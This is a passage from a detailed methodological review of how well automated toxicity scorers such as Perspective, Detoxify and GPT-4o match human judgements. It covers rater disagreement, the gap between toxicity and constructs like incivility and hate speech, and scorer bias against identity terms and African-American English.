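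With 100 texts per dataset, the margins of error are wide, and those two datasets cover constructs that only partly overlap with toxicity. In a more informative comparison from the same study, Arhin and colleagues relabelled the texts themselves under several rules, one of which was to call a text offensive whenever it contained an offensive word. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the original version of Detoxify agreed with these labels 83% of the time, compared with 56% for the dataset's own labels. Its scores seem to follow the presence of offensive words much more closely than people's judgement of the whole text.

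*Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2025) reports a much larger test of several scorers, including the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The test used held-out Civil Comments and the comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan that Kumar and colleagues had collected. The average error in the table is the mean distance between a score and the human toxicity rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

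| Scorer | Correlation with raters, Civil Comments | Correlation with raters, Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | Average error, Twitter, Reddit and 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Detoxify "unbiased" | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

Detoxify did slightly worse than Perspective at matching the pattern of the ratings and slightly better at matching their level. Both did far better on Civil Comments, where the test comments came from the same source as their training data. A social scientist who scores tweets should expect results closer to the second column than the first, though the second column probably understates agreement because its comments were selected by Perspective score.

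These two studies are limited evidence on such a widely used tool. One covers only 300 texts, and the other relies on ratings not collected for this purpose. Neither includes Detoxify's multilingual version.

### Agreement between scorers

Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, scored 5 million political tweets posted by Americans from 2014 to early 2022. Perspective's scores correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and at 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation tool. OpenAI's tool has no toxicity score, so they used the highest of its category scores.

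Despite these correlations, the tools' average scores can differ greatly. The average tweet scored 0.19 on Perspective, 0.11 on Detoxify and 0.12 on OpenAI's tool. A researcher reporting average toxicity for the same tweets would get a figure about 70% higher from Perspective than from Detoxify.

Shared errors are a bigger problem when researchers use one scorer to check another. If two scorers each have a correlation of 0.4 with human ratings and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other would be about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A much higher correlation means the scorers share something that the ratings don't capture, and shared training data is an obvious possible cause.

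Hanley and Durumeric trained their own scorer on Civil Comments, and its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with Perspective's. If the two scorers' errors were unrelated, the correlation would have been about 0.64 on text like Civil Comments and 0.17 on text like the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan sample. Part of the excess is harmless, because ratings from a few people are noisy and both scorers can detect real toxicity that a small panel misses. But noise can't fully explain the scorers' low correlations with human ratings on the second sample, because GPT-4o reached 0.62 with the same ratings.

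*Why So Toxic?* (2022) shows that two scorers can agree with each other but match human raters poorly. The team used Perspective to measure toxic replies from chatbots and compared it with another scorer, ToxicBert. The two gave the same yes/no answer 96% of the time. But Perspective had an F1 of 0.58 and ToxicBert 0.52 against the majority view of three of the study's authors, and about half of each scorer's flags were wrong. The team still judged Perspective accurate enough for its purpose, which may be fair, but its agreement with ToxicBert isn't evidence of that.

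Scorers with different training data tend to agree less. *Whispering Experts* looked for a public replacement for Perspective and found that most models trained on other data agreed less with Perspective, although the paper describes them as reasonable toxicity classifiers. Choosing a replacement by its agreement with Perspective therefore favours models trained on Jigsaw's labels, whether or not those labels suit the study. Low agreement between two scorers is more informative than high agreement, because it means at least one of them is wrong about many texts.

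### The limit set by disagreement among raters

Toxicity scorers give each text a single number, although human raters often disagree about the same text. In Kumar and colleagues' sample, all five raters chose the same point on the scale for only 15% of comments. That sample over-represented disputed comments, but raters also disagree about randomly sampled texts. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.32 for Saveski and colleagues' random tweets, lower than the 0.45 for personal attacks on Wikipedia.

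Pairs of coders on a research team agree much more closely. The kappa was 0.79 for the TikTok coders and 0.81 for those who labelled the influence campaigns. Training and a shared codebook help, but two colleagues trained on one definition may agree with each other more than either would agree with the public. Unanimity also becomes rarer as a panel grows. On one of Arhin and colleagues' datasets, two coders agreed on 81% of texts, but all five agreed on only 56%.

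Disagreement among raters limits how closely any scorer can match them. If 60% of readers find a comment toxic, the best possible yes/no answer is wrong for the other 40%. Researchers rarely see this limit because they usually replace raters' individual answers with the majority answer before testing the scorer. Gordon and colleagues examined the effect in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), which Kumar and colleagues summarise as suggesting that disagreement between raters may explain why classifiers excel on benchmarks but do poorly in practice.

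In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, 80 offend nobody and the other 20 each offend 60% of readers. A scorer that flags exactly those 20 gets a perfect F1 score of 1 when judged against majority labels. Its F1 falls to 0.75 when judged against individual readers' opinions, because only 60% of readers agree with each flag.

Small panels can also make a scorer look worse than it is. When three random readers judge a comment that offends 60% of people, the majority will call it harmless about 35% of the time, and a scorer that flagged it will be counted as wrong. This probably helps explain why Perspective did better on the tweets where all three raters in Saveski and colleagues' study agreed. Accuracy rose from 82% to 91%, and F1 from 0.63 to 0.73. Those tweets were presumably also easier to classify. The higher figures fairly describe how Perspective handles clear cases, but a researcher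 with millions of posts also has to score the unclear ones.

Scores can't match human raters as closely on narrower attributes such as insult and threat, because raters agree less with each other on these. Raters in Kumar and colleagues' study could mark why they found a comment toxic. Even when all five agreed that a comment was toxic, they picked identical sets of categories only 0.4% of the time. The median group's agreement on categories was 0.10 on a version of kappa for several raters. Agreement was low partly because raters could choose several categories, which makes an exact match unlikely. Still, a study that reports insults and identity attacks separately needs separate human labels for each, because a scorer that agrees well with raters on overall toxicity may not do so on either of these.

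### Whose judgement a score predicts

Some of the disagreement among raters follows from who they are, so a larger panel alone would not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues estimated how the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic varied with a rater's background, holding other traits constant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it was not. They were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of online abuse, but 0.78 times as high for people who had only seen others abused.

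In terms of probability, if a rater who is not LGBTQ+ has a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater would have a 41% chance. Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly, nor did men and women. This is mildly reassuring for studies of American politics, although an average over all comments can hide opposite reactions to particular ones.

Agreement can depend on raters' beliefs as well as their background. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2021) compared Perspective's scores for 571 posts with people's ratings of how racist the posts were. For the anti-Black posts, the correlation was 0.29 among raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs and 0.17 among those who scored low. Neither correlation is strong, and the raters were judging racism, not toxicity. Still, Perspective agreed more with the raters who held more racist beliefs,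 and a researcher measuring anti-Black abuse on a platform would be unlikely to choose that group as the reference.

One response is to adjust the scorer to each person. Kumar and colleagues gave each rater a personal threshold and tried to predict which comments that rater would rather not see. Accuracy rose to 68%, from 37% with a single threshold for everyone. Each personal threshold was based on only 20 comments, and they describe no test on new comments, so some of the gain is probably overfitting. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped much less, improving accuracy by a fifth at best. People within a group evidently disagree a lot too, so a researcher can't simply score the posts once for each group.

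More elaborate models learn from each rater's past answers. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 such algorithms on 46 English datasets, including the Wikipedia comments behind Perspective. The number of ratings a person had given made no significant difference to the algorithms' errors, but errors were larger for raters who often disagreed with others. This is a problem for the approach because a majority vote also loses these raters' views.

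Researchers often need only decide whose reaction they want to measure and recruit those people as raters. A study of how abuse affects gay politicians needs a different panel from a study of what the average voter considers rude. The scorer gives a comment the same score in both studies, but that score may be a good measure in only one of them.

### Language models as raters

Researchers increasingly use large language models to label toxicity instead. Of the three scorers in the table, which come from Hanley and Durumeric's comparison, GPT-4o correlated best with raters on the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan comments and worst on Civil Comments. Perspective and Detoxify had an advantage on Civil Comments because they were trained on comments from that source. Perspective was at a disadvantage on the other sample because a disproportionate share of the comments came from the range where its scores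 were least decisive. Because of these differences between the samples, neither result alone shows which tool is better in general.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked language models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. At least 50 American members of the relevant group had judged each of the 120 comments for themselves, and the models didn't see those judgements. For women's ratings, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's yes/no answers.

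The reason is statistical. If a share *p* of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of *k* members' answers has an expected squared error of

*p*(1 − *p*) / *k*,

which is large when *k* is small. A model's squared error is its bias squared plus its variance. The variance is low, because a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so it beats a small panel whenever its bias is modest.

Matching a panel of three to five people is not a demanding standard, however. When 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, a panel of that size typically misses the true share by 22 to 28 percentage points. Perspective was trained on labels of about this quality, since Jigsaw used three to ten raters per comment. Adding people keeps reducing a human panel's error, whereas rerunning the same model barely helps because its bias stays the same.

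Amin and colleagues also found that letting a model reason at length before answering could make its estimates worse. The model tended to shift from estimating what people would say to applying a rule about what counts as toxic. They still recommend human raters for small or very specific groups, since a model's training text may contain little about them beyond stereotypes.

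## Using toxicity scores to measure incivility, hate speech or harm

Even a scorer that matched its raters perfectly would measure only what Jigsaw asked them to judge. Social scientists usually want to study something else, such as incivility in parliament, hatred of a minority or damage to democracy. Each of these overlaps with toxicity to a different degree, so a score can be a fair measure of one and a bad measure of another.

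### Five constructs

Authors define these terms in different ways. The definitions below are common ones, and the texts are invented.

| Construct | Working definition | A text that fits | A text that doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave | "This recipe is garbage and so are you" | "The president should put off the election until the polls improve" |
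| Political incivility | Hostile, disrespectful or contemptuous political language | "The minister is a coward and a liar" | "This recipe is garbage and so are you" |
| Intolerance | Denies a group equal respect or rights | "People of that faith should not be allowed to vote" | "The minister is a coward and a liar" |
| Hate speech | Targets a social group with intent to cause harm | "Drive the vermin out of our town", about refugees | "Drive the vermin out of our town", about rats |
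| Harm | A bad effect on a person or a society | "She lives at 14 Mill Lane and gets home at six", sent to a stalker | "This recipe is garbage and so are you", between friends who both laugh |

Political scientists increasingly distinguish rudeness from intolerance. Pendzel, Lotan and colleagues (2024) do so for political tweets in *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility*. Zhang, Amsler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Spread of Online Incivility in Brazilian Politics*, use four categories: impoliteness, violent political rhetoric, hate speech and stereotyping, and threats to democratic institutions. They argue that earlier automated studies mostly measured impoliteness or toxicity and missed other behaviour that undermines democratic values. The sentence about postponing the election contains no rude words but belongs in their fourth category.

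Many researchers use toxicity scores to measure incivility. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) argues that a toxicity scorer should detect political incivility because people associate incivility with rudeness, which is part of Perspective's definition of toxicity. It counts a US legislator's post as uncivil if Detoxify scores it above 0.82, a threshold chosen by manual annotation. By that rule, 0.8% of the tweets were uncivil, and 47.1% of Democratic legislators had posted at least one, compared with 32.6% of Republicans. The comparison may be sound for rude language, but it does not show which party's legislators more often attacked the legitimacy of an election.

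The choice of construct can also change how large the problem appears. Törnberg and Chueri found some incivility in about 22% of parliamentarians' tweets and severe incivility in about 5%. Those tweets came from 26 countries, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.8%, but geography is unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap.

How uncivil a political attack seems depends partly on its context and on who is judging it. In the experiments reported in *Incivility Does Not Exist*, people perceived an attack as more uncivil when it came from a candidate described as aggressive, or when the surrounding campaign was full of incivility. People with populist beliefs or authoritarian tendencies perceived less incivility. A scorer that receives only the text gives the attack the same score regardless of the candidate, the campaign or the reader.

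### The dispute over the US Congress

Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, scored 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress posted between 2009 and 2019. The average Perspective score rose from 11.8 to 14.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, which they report as a 23% increase in incivility. They call the classifier validated because its scores correlated at 0.63 with human observers' ratings (0.65 for Democratic observers and 0.58 for Republican ones). They define incivility as impolite language that observers typically find rude or disrespectful, so their construct is close to Perspective's.

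Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), in *Incivility or Invalidity?*, compared Perspective's scores with human coding of political incivility and found that no threshold produced an F1 above 0.33.

These results look contradictory, but both could be true of the same scorer on the same tweets. The correlation describes how scores and ratings move together across the whole range, while F1 depends on picking out the uncivil tweets, which are rare. Suppose that scores and perceived incivility are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve) with a correlation of 0.63, and that coders label the most uncivil tweets "uncivil". The best F1 that any threshold can then reach depends on how many tweets get that label:

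| Share of tweets that coders call uncivil | Best possible F1 |
| --- | --- |
| 3% | 0.29 |
| 5% | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.42 |

The 3% row is realistic. American University's *To Tweet or Not to Tweet* describes a study that classified about 3% of nearly 5 million congressional tweets from 2009 to 2020 as uncivil.

The maximum of 0.33 also reveals something about the test. A threshold of zero flags every tweet, so recall is 1 and precision equals the prevalence, *p*. F1 is then

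2*p* / (1 + *p*),

which stays at or below 0.33 only if *p* is at most about 20%. The coders must therefore have found incivility in no more than a fifth of the tweets. On a sample that was half uncivil, flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.67. Some of the low F1 reflects rarity, and some may reflect a definition of incivility further from rudeness than the one Frimer and colleagues used.

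If a scorer's precision and recall are both one third, two in three of its flags are wrong and it misses two in three uncivil tweets. Its flags are therefore unsuitable for counting uncivil tweets or studying who replied to them.

Frimer and colleagues averaged the raw scores of 1.3 million tweets without a threshold, so random errors almost cancel out and don't refute the trend. The trend is doubtful only if the errors changed over the decade. If members of Congress began to tweet more about grim subjects, for example, the average could rise without anyone becoming ruder. One of the high-scoring examples from 2019 accuses Virginia's governor of endorsing infanticide. It scored 47.6, and it's hard to tell how much of that came from the accusation and how much from the word "infanticide".

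Frimer and colleagues have good evidence against this explanation. They found that speeches on the floor of Congress did not become more uncivil between 1995 and 2020, although members presumably discussed much the same subjects there as on Twitter. The rise on Twitter also generally appeared when they counted swearwords, uncivil words and hate speech. When they controlled for language that expresses moral outrage, the rise became smaller but did not disappear.

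Another weakness in their data, which they acknowledge, is that Twitter released at most 3,240 tweets per account, so the early tweets of prolific members, who tended to be less civil, were missing. Scores rose by 0.33 points a year in the simplest model, but by only 0.23 to 0.25 in models that compared each politician with their own earlier tweets. So about a quarter to a third of the raw rise came from changes in whose tweets were in the data.

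Törnberg and Chueri provide support using a different instrument, GPT-4.1, which graded about 2.7% of parliamentarians' tweets as severely uncivil in 2017 and 5.8% in 2021–2022. Their 26 countries include the United States, but nearly half of that period falls after Frimer and colleagues' data end, and the overall rate could have risen even if the rate in Congress did not.

The evidence therefore supports the direction of the trend in Congress fairly well, but not the 23% increase, which is calculated as if a score of zero meant no incivility at all. The blandest examples that Frimer and colleagues print score about 6.4. The average rose from 5.4 to 8.1 points above that score, a 50% increase in the same data. Neither percentage means that members posted 23% or 50% more uncivil tweets.

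### Incivility on television news

Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) raise a stronger objection to average scores in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*. They used February 2019 transcripts of PBS NewsHour, MSNBC's The Rachel Maddow Show and Fox News's Hannity. Two raters judged each of 219 excerpts, about 200 words long, on four ten-point scales such as polite to rude and calm to agitated. The incivility score was the average of these ratings.

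The raters found Hannity the least civil, Maddow about two points more civil, and NewsHour one point more civil than Maddow. Perspective also put Hannity at the uncivil end, but it scored NewsHour as significantly less civil than Maddow. A researcher who relied on the scores would have ranked Maddow and NewsHour in the wrong order.

Perspective's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.51 for the excerpts. For whole transcripts, Hede and colleagues compared the number of speaking turns that Perspective scored at 0.5 or above with the number a reader had marked as uncivil, and the correlation was 0.29. Disagreement among the raters can't explain much of this, since most pairs of raters correlated at 0.75 or higher.

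Much of the problem came from differences in style between the shows. Incivility on Hannity resembled incivility in online comments, with name-calling and labels for opponents, and Perspective's scores rose with it. Incivility on Maddow was sarcastic. One excerpt wondered aloud whether anything in this presidency was really settled before Fox & Friends announced it. The raters gave it 7.5 out of 10 for incivility, and Perspective gave it 0.12. A scorer with this pattern of errors makes parties, programmes or countries that prefer sarcasm to swearing look more civil than they are.

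Perspective's scores also did not distinguish excerpts that people found perfectly civil from ones they found borderline. The scores began to rise only once the human rating passed about six. This matters for interpreting tweets from Congress, which scored below 15 out of 100 on average. A small rise in that average can come from a few more insults or from slightly higher scores on thousands of courteous tweets. Hede and colleagues' result suggests that the second kind of change carries little information about civility. Publishing each year's full distribution of scores would let readers see which happened.

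Their test also has limits. The raters were students at one university, and most of the excerpts surrounded a passage a reader had already picked out as notably civil or uncivil. If the 501-character cut-off that Talas and Hutchings found was already in place, Perspective processed less than half of each excerpt. But a social scientist who scored the same transcripts would have faced the same cut-off, so the practical warning still applies.

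### Hate speech

Whether a text is hate speech depends on whom it is about and whether its author endorses the hostility in it. Perspective's identity-attack attribute comes closest to measuring hate speech, and Mihaljević and Steffen (2023), in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, show what it can and can't detect. They used 3,642 German Telegram and Twitter posts from the COVID-19 pandemic, which a team of nine had coded for antisemitism. About 19% of the posts expressed antisemitism or discussed it.

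Perspective's median identity-attack score was 0.70 for antisemitic posts and 0.33 for the rest. The median was highest, at 0.83, for explicit antisemitism and fell to 0.53 for coded forms that never mention Jews.

When the posts were split by stance, those that criticised antisemitism scored higher than those that endorsed it on every attribute except threat. This makes sense because the program responds to words, and people who object to a hateful idea usually have to name it. For a researcher, this is worse than random error because a wave of protest against antisemitism would raise the average score.

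Ranking the Telegram and Twitter samples by median severe toxicity score would put the less antisemitic one on top. About 14% of the Telegram posts dealt with antisemitism and nearly all of those endorsed it, so roughly 13% of the sample was antisemitic. On Twitter, 56% of posts dealt with it but only about 16% of those endorsed it, so about 9% of the sample was antisemitic. Yet the median score was 0.29 on Twitter and 0.18 on Telegram. Other insults in the posts also affect those medians, and Mihaljević and Steffen chose the tweets by keyword, so the figures don't describe the platforms as a whole.

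Some of the scorers' errors come from the human labels they were trained on. Mihaljević and Steffen found a comment in Jigsaw's public training data that used an old antisemitic trope about blood. Only about a third of the 54 crowdworkers who judged it called it toxic. Presumably many didn't recognise the trope, and a model trained on their answers is unlikely to learn that it's hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *HateDay*, tested hate speech classifiers on real-world samples of posts. Perspective did poorly, but it beat the models that academic researchers had built. This result is useful for choosing between existing tools, but it is no reason to trust a published rate of hate speech, since the best of several poor classifiers can still get the rate badly wrong.

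### Ways to get closer to the construct

The most economical remedy is to stop treating the toxicity score as the answer and use it as one clue among several. Kirchmair, Koban and Matthes (2026) take this approach with 4,000 YouTube comments, using several Perspective attributes together to predict incivility and intolerance. In a model of this type, the researcher first has people code a sample for the construct, then estimates how much weight each attribute deserves:

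log-odds of intolerance = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × insult + *b*₂ × identity attack + *b*₃ × profanity + …

The weights for incivility can differ from those for intolerance. For example, profanity might count heavily towards incivility but hardly at all towards intolerance. The human coding therefore ties the result to the study's own definition, whereas an off-the-shelf toxicity score is not tied to it.

Weighting the attributes can't add information that none of them contains. If a polite proposal to disenfranchise a minority scores near zero on every attribute, no set of weights will detect it. Weighting also wouldn't help much with the posts Mihaljević and Steffen studied, because posts criticizing antisemitism scored higher than antisemitic posts on almost every attribute.

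Kennedy and colleagues (2020) go further back and change what raters do. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, they break hate speech down into several questions, from mild ones about disrespect to severe ones about violence, and combine the answers into one scale. The statistical model behind the scale comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, for yes/no answers, the probability *p* that a rater answers yes follows

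log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *θ* − *δ* − *α*.

Here *θ* is how hateful the comment is, *δ* is how severe the question is, and *α* is how reluctant the rater is to say yes. For a comment with *θ* = 1, a rater with *α* = 0 would say yes to "Is it disrespectful?" (*δ* = −1) 88% of the time and to "Does it call for violence?" (*δ* = 3) 12% of the time. A more reluctant rater, with *α* = 1, would say yes 73% and 5% of the time.

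Kennedy and colleagues' scale corrects a defect of Perspective's scores, which reflect how many raters object to a comment but not how strongly they object. On this scale, a comment that everyone finds slightly rude ranks below one that half the raters read as a call for violence. The scale also adjusts for strict and lenient raters, whereas a simple vote share averages them. However, it requires a large new set of labels and assumes that its questions line up from mild to severe on a single dimension. A courteous argument for expelling a minority fits that assumption poorly, because raters would answer "no" to the mild question about insults and "yes" to a much more severe one.

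Other evidence suggests that Perspective's scores work better for people or parties than for single posts. In *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility*, Hopp, Vargo and colleagues (2020), whose team included Jigsaw staff, compared people's own reports of how much they engaged in uncivil political communication online with Perspective's scores for their posts. People who admitted to incivility also tended to post text that Perspective scored as uncivil. Similarly, Törnberg and Chueri's party-level results on populism and on being in government had the same direction when they used Perspective's scores instead of GPT-4.1's grades.

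Averaging explains much of this. Suppose that only 10% of the variation in scores between posts reflects lasting differences between their authors. The reliability of an average over *n* posts, meaning the share of its variation that reflects those differences, is

0.1*n* / (1 + 0.1(*n* − 1)).

That figure is 10% for one post and 85% for 50 posts. A scorer that is nearly useless for judging a single tweet can therefore be decent at ranking people when it scores many of their tweets.

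However, averaging does not remove errors that recur in all of a person's posts. Someone who swears cheerfully among friends will look uncivil after 50 posts and after 5,000. Self-reports also miss some incivility, possibly the same incivility that Perspective misses. Habitually sarcastic people may not consider their sarcasm uncivil, and Perspective will probably give their posts low scores, so they will appear civil on both measures.

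### From toxicity to harm

Perspective's definition of toxicity includes a claim about harm, that toxic comments drive people out of discussions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment against this claim, *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 2025), in which hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on social media.

There are two plausible defenses of the definition. People can leave one discussion but stay on the site, perhaps to join another argument. An average can also hide opposite reactions, for example if most users linger over a quarrel while the few it targets log off. The experiment also doesn't show that toxicity is harmless, since people often keep reading things that upset them.

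Harm also depends on facts that no text score records, beginning with how many people saw the post. Frimer and colleagues estimate that the most uncivil congressional tweets got about twice as many retweets as the most civil ones in 2009 and nearly 15 times as many in 2019. Suppose that 3% of tweets were uncivil in both years and all of them had this advantage. Their share of all retweets would have gone from 6% to 32%:

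- 2009: (0.03 × 2) / (0.03 × 2 + 0.97) = 0.06
- 2019: (0.03 × 15) / (0.03 × 15 + 0.97) = 0.32

The estimate compares the two extremes of the scale, so the real change must have been smaller. But the example shows that the public could have seen far more incivility in 2019 even if politicians had behaved as they did in 2009, in which case the average score per tweet would not have changed.

Harm also depends on who is targeted. Wippell's *How Gender Alters the Costs of Political Toxicity* summarises research by Gregory Eady and Anne Rasmussen, who find that women in politics may face toxicity more often and bear a greater burden from it. If so, two politicians who receive replies with the same average score may not be harmed equally. Kumar and colleagues add that content too mild to break a platform's rules can still hurt people, so a high threshold doesn't isolate the harmful content in a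 collection. The stalker's message in the table, for example, would probably get a very low score.

Whether rude language damages democracy is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. Bøggild and Jensen (2024), in *When politicians behave badly*, find that incivility between politicians has negative democratic and social consequences. Citizens in their study could tell personal incivility from conflict over issues, which suggests that fierce but civil debate doesn't do the same damage. According to notes on snurb.info from a 2024 talk by the communication scholar Rossini, automated measures mainly pick up profanity and insults, and it's unclear whether these harm democracies at all. The two positions can be reconciled, because Bøggild and Jensen studied politicians, whose conduct towards one another is part of how a democracy works, and their findings may not apply to a stranger swearing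 under a news story.

Researchers who write about harm need to measure it directly, with data on who left, who stopped posting, who felt threatened or whose trust fell. *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media* (Motte, 2025) links the dates of toxic tweets by members of Congress to a large survey of voters to see how the voters responded. In a design like this, the score only has to identify the days on which a politician was unusually toxic, and the survey answers provide the evidence of the effect on voters.

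## Which texts receive wrong scores

Perspective gives high scores to harmless texts that contain words common in abuse, and low scores to abusive texts that don't contain them. Its error rates therefore depend on how the people in a study write.

The best recent evidence comes from an audit of Perspective and four other commercial moderation services. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested the services in 2024 on four collections of English texts that already had human labels. Half the texts in each collection were abusive. For each text, the team took the highest relevant score and flagged the text if that score was above 0.5. These were Perspective's results:

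| Collection | Kind of text | Harmless texts flagged | Abusive texts missed | Share of all texts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Comments | Longer comments from news sites | 3% | 21% | 41% |
| HateXplain | Short posts, open hate | 42% | 21% | 61% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Posts that imply stereotypes | 22% | 55% | 33% |
| ToxiGen | Partly machine-written, implicit hate | 1% | 75% | 13% |

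The last column follows from the two error rates. A researcher who counted flags would conclude that HateXplain contains nearly five times as much abuse as ToxiGen, although the true share is 50% in both. None of these rates applies directly to ordinary social media, where abuse is much rarer, but comparing a forum full of open insults with one full of insinuation could produce the same kind of error. Language can also affect scores. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found in *Toxic Bias* that German text gets higher scores than text in other languages.

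Hartmann and colleagues read a random sample of the errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen to find their causes. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each word adds to the score by masking words in different combinations. The two coders' agreement (kappa) was about 0.6 in a test round, so the shares in the table below are approximate. The table omits a few rarer causes.

| Harmless texts that Perspective flagged | Share | Hateful texts that Perspective missed | Share |
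| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slur used without hate | 23% | Implicit hate | 24% |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16% | Hate in a descriptive statement | 20% |
| Hateful after all, in the coders' view | 13% | Coders unsure | 12% |
| Coders unsure | 11% | Not hateful after all, in the coders' view | 11% |
| Counterspeech (criticism of hate) | 9% | Group named indirectly | 8% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 6% | Positive words | 8% |
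| Profanity | 6% | Negation | 2% |
| Dialect | 5% | Unusual spelling | 2% |

The coders attributed roughly one in eight of the apparent errors to mistakes in the collection's labels. Perspective's true error rates on these collections are therefore probably somewhat lower than those in the first table, but not by enough to change the pattern.

### How an identity word becomes a cue for abuse

Jigsaw's early models gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the Wikipedia comments used for training. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in a test sample from the same source were toxic. If the training data had the same rate, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

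0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58.

The same calculation for other words gives:

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied share toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

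A model's best prediction from the word "gay" alone would be a toxicity score of 0.58. With enough harmless examples, the model could learn that the surrounding words matter more, but the 127,820 training comments included only about 270 harmless ones with "gay" and about 40 with "queer".

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* gives the same explanation and adds that the labels on these comments were correct. It also states that most comments containing identity terms were toxic. In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia data, this seems true of only one of the 13 words they list, "gay". But a word can raise a score even when most comments containing it are not toxic, as long as it appears in a larger share of toxic comments than of other comments.

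Because the labels were correct, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw could try to fix the problem by adding harmless Wikipedia passages that contained the identity words. They added 4,620, and 99.5% of the 1,000 passages checked were harmless. They balanced the data separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length. They then tested the model on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …".

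The AUC on these sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while the AUC on ordinary comments barely changed. This means that when comparing a toxic sentence with a harmless one, the model ranked them in the wrong order 4.0% of the time, down from 4.8%. The gain is modest, but the amount of extra data doesn't explain it, since adding the same number of random passages lowered the AUC to 0.946.

Dixon and colleagues also showed that validating a scorer on each group separately can miss this kind of error. In their simulated example, a model gives higher scores to all comments containing "short", toxic or not. The AUC is 0.93 for comments with "short", for those with "tall" and for those with "average". For all the comments together it is only 0.79, because harmless comments with "short" score higher than many toxic comments from the other groups. A researcher who validated a scorer separately on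 two communities could find it excellent in both and still compare them incorrectly.

Template sentences are much simpler than real ones, so *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced a large test set of real comments in which crowdworkers had marked references to identity.

Jigsaw's remedy did not remove the problem from the public tool. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that a set of identity sentences that had scored high in 2017 got very similar scores three years later. By 2024, Perspective showed signs of progress. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% of its false positives in Hartmann and colleagues' audit, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four services. But "gay", "queer" and "black" were still among the words that contributed most to its false positives.

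The audit also tested sentences in which only the identity word changed, for example from "Being gay is great" to "Being straight is great". Words for LGBTQ people raised the score on every service. The effect was largest for "gay", which added 0.24 on average, enough to lift many harmless sentences over a threshold. Words for Latino people usually scored lower than the matching words for white people. A study comparing how much abuse LGBTQ and Latino people receive would therefore have errors in opposite directions for the two groups.

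Replacements for Perspective could also learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity if texts about that group are more often toxic in their training data. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, combined several existing datasets into a new one and had students label 11,498 of the texts. About 75% of the texts about Black people were toxic, compared with 33% of those about Native Americans.

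### When raters misread a dialect

African-American English poses a different problem because the human labels are themselves unreliable. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that features of the dialect correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. Raters in their experiment were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was in African-American English.

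More data won't fix this kind of error if the same raters label it in the same way. A researcher's own validity check can also fail if the coders don't know the dialect, because they may misread the same tweets and agree with the scorer's wrong scores.

Some evidence suggests that Perspective reflects a particular view of African-American English. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, its scores for posts in the dialect correlated more strongly with the racism ratings given by linguistic purists, who value "proper" English, than with those given by other raters (a difference of 0.14). The corresponding difference between white raters and others was 0.08, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

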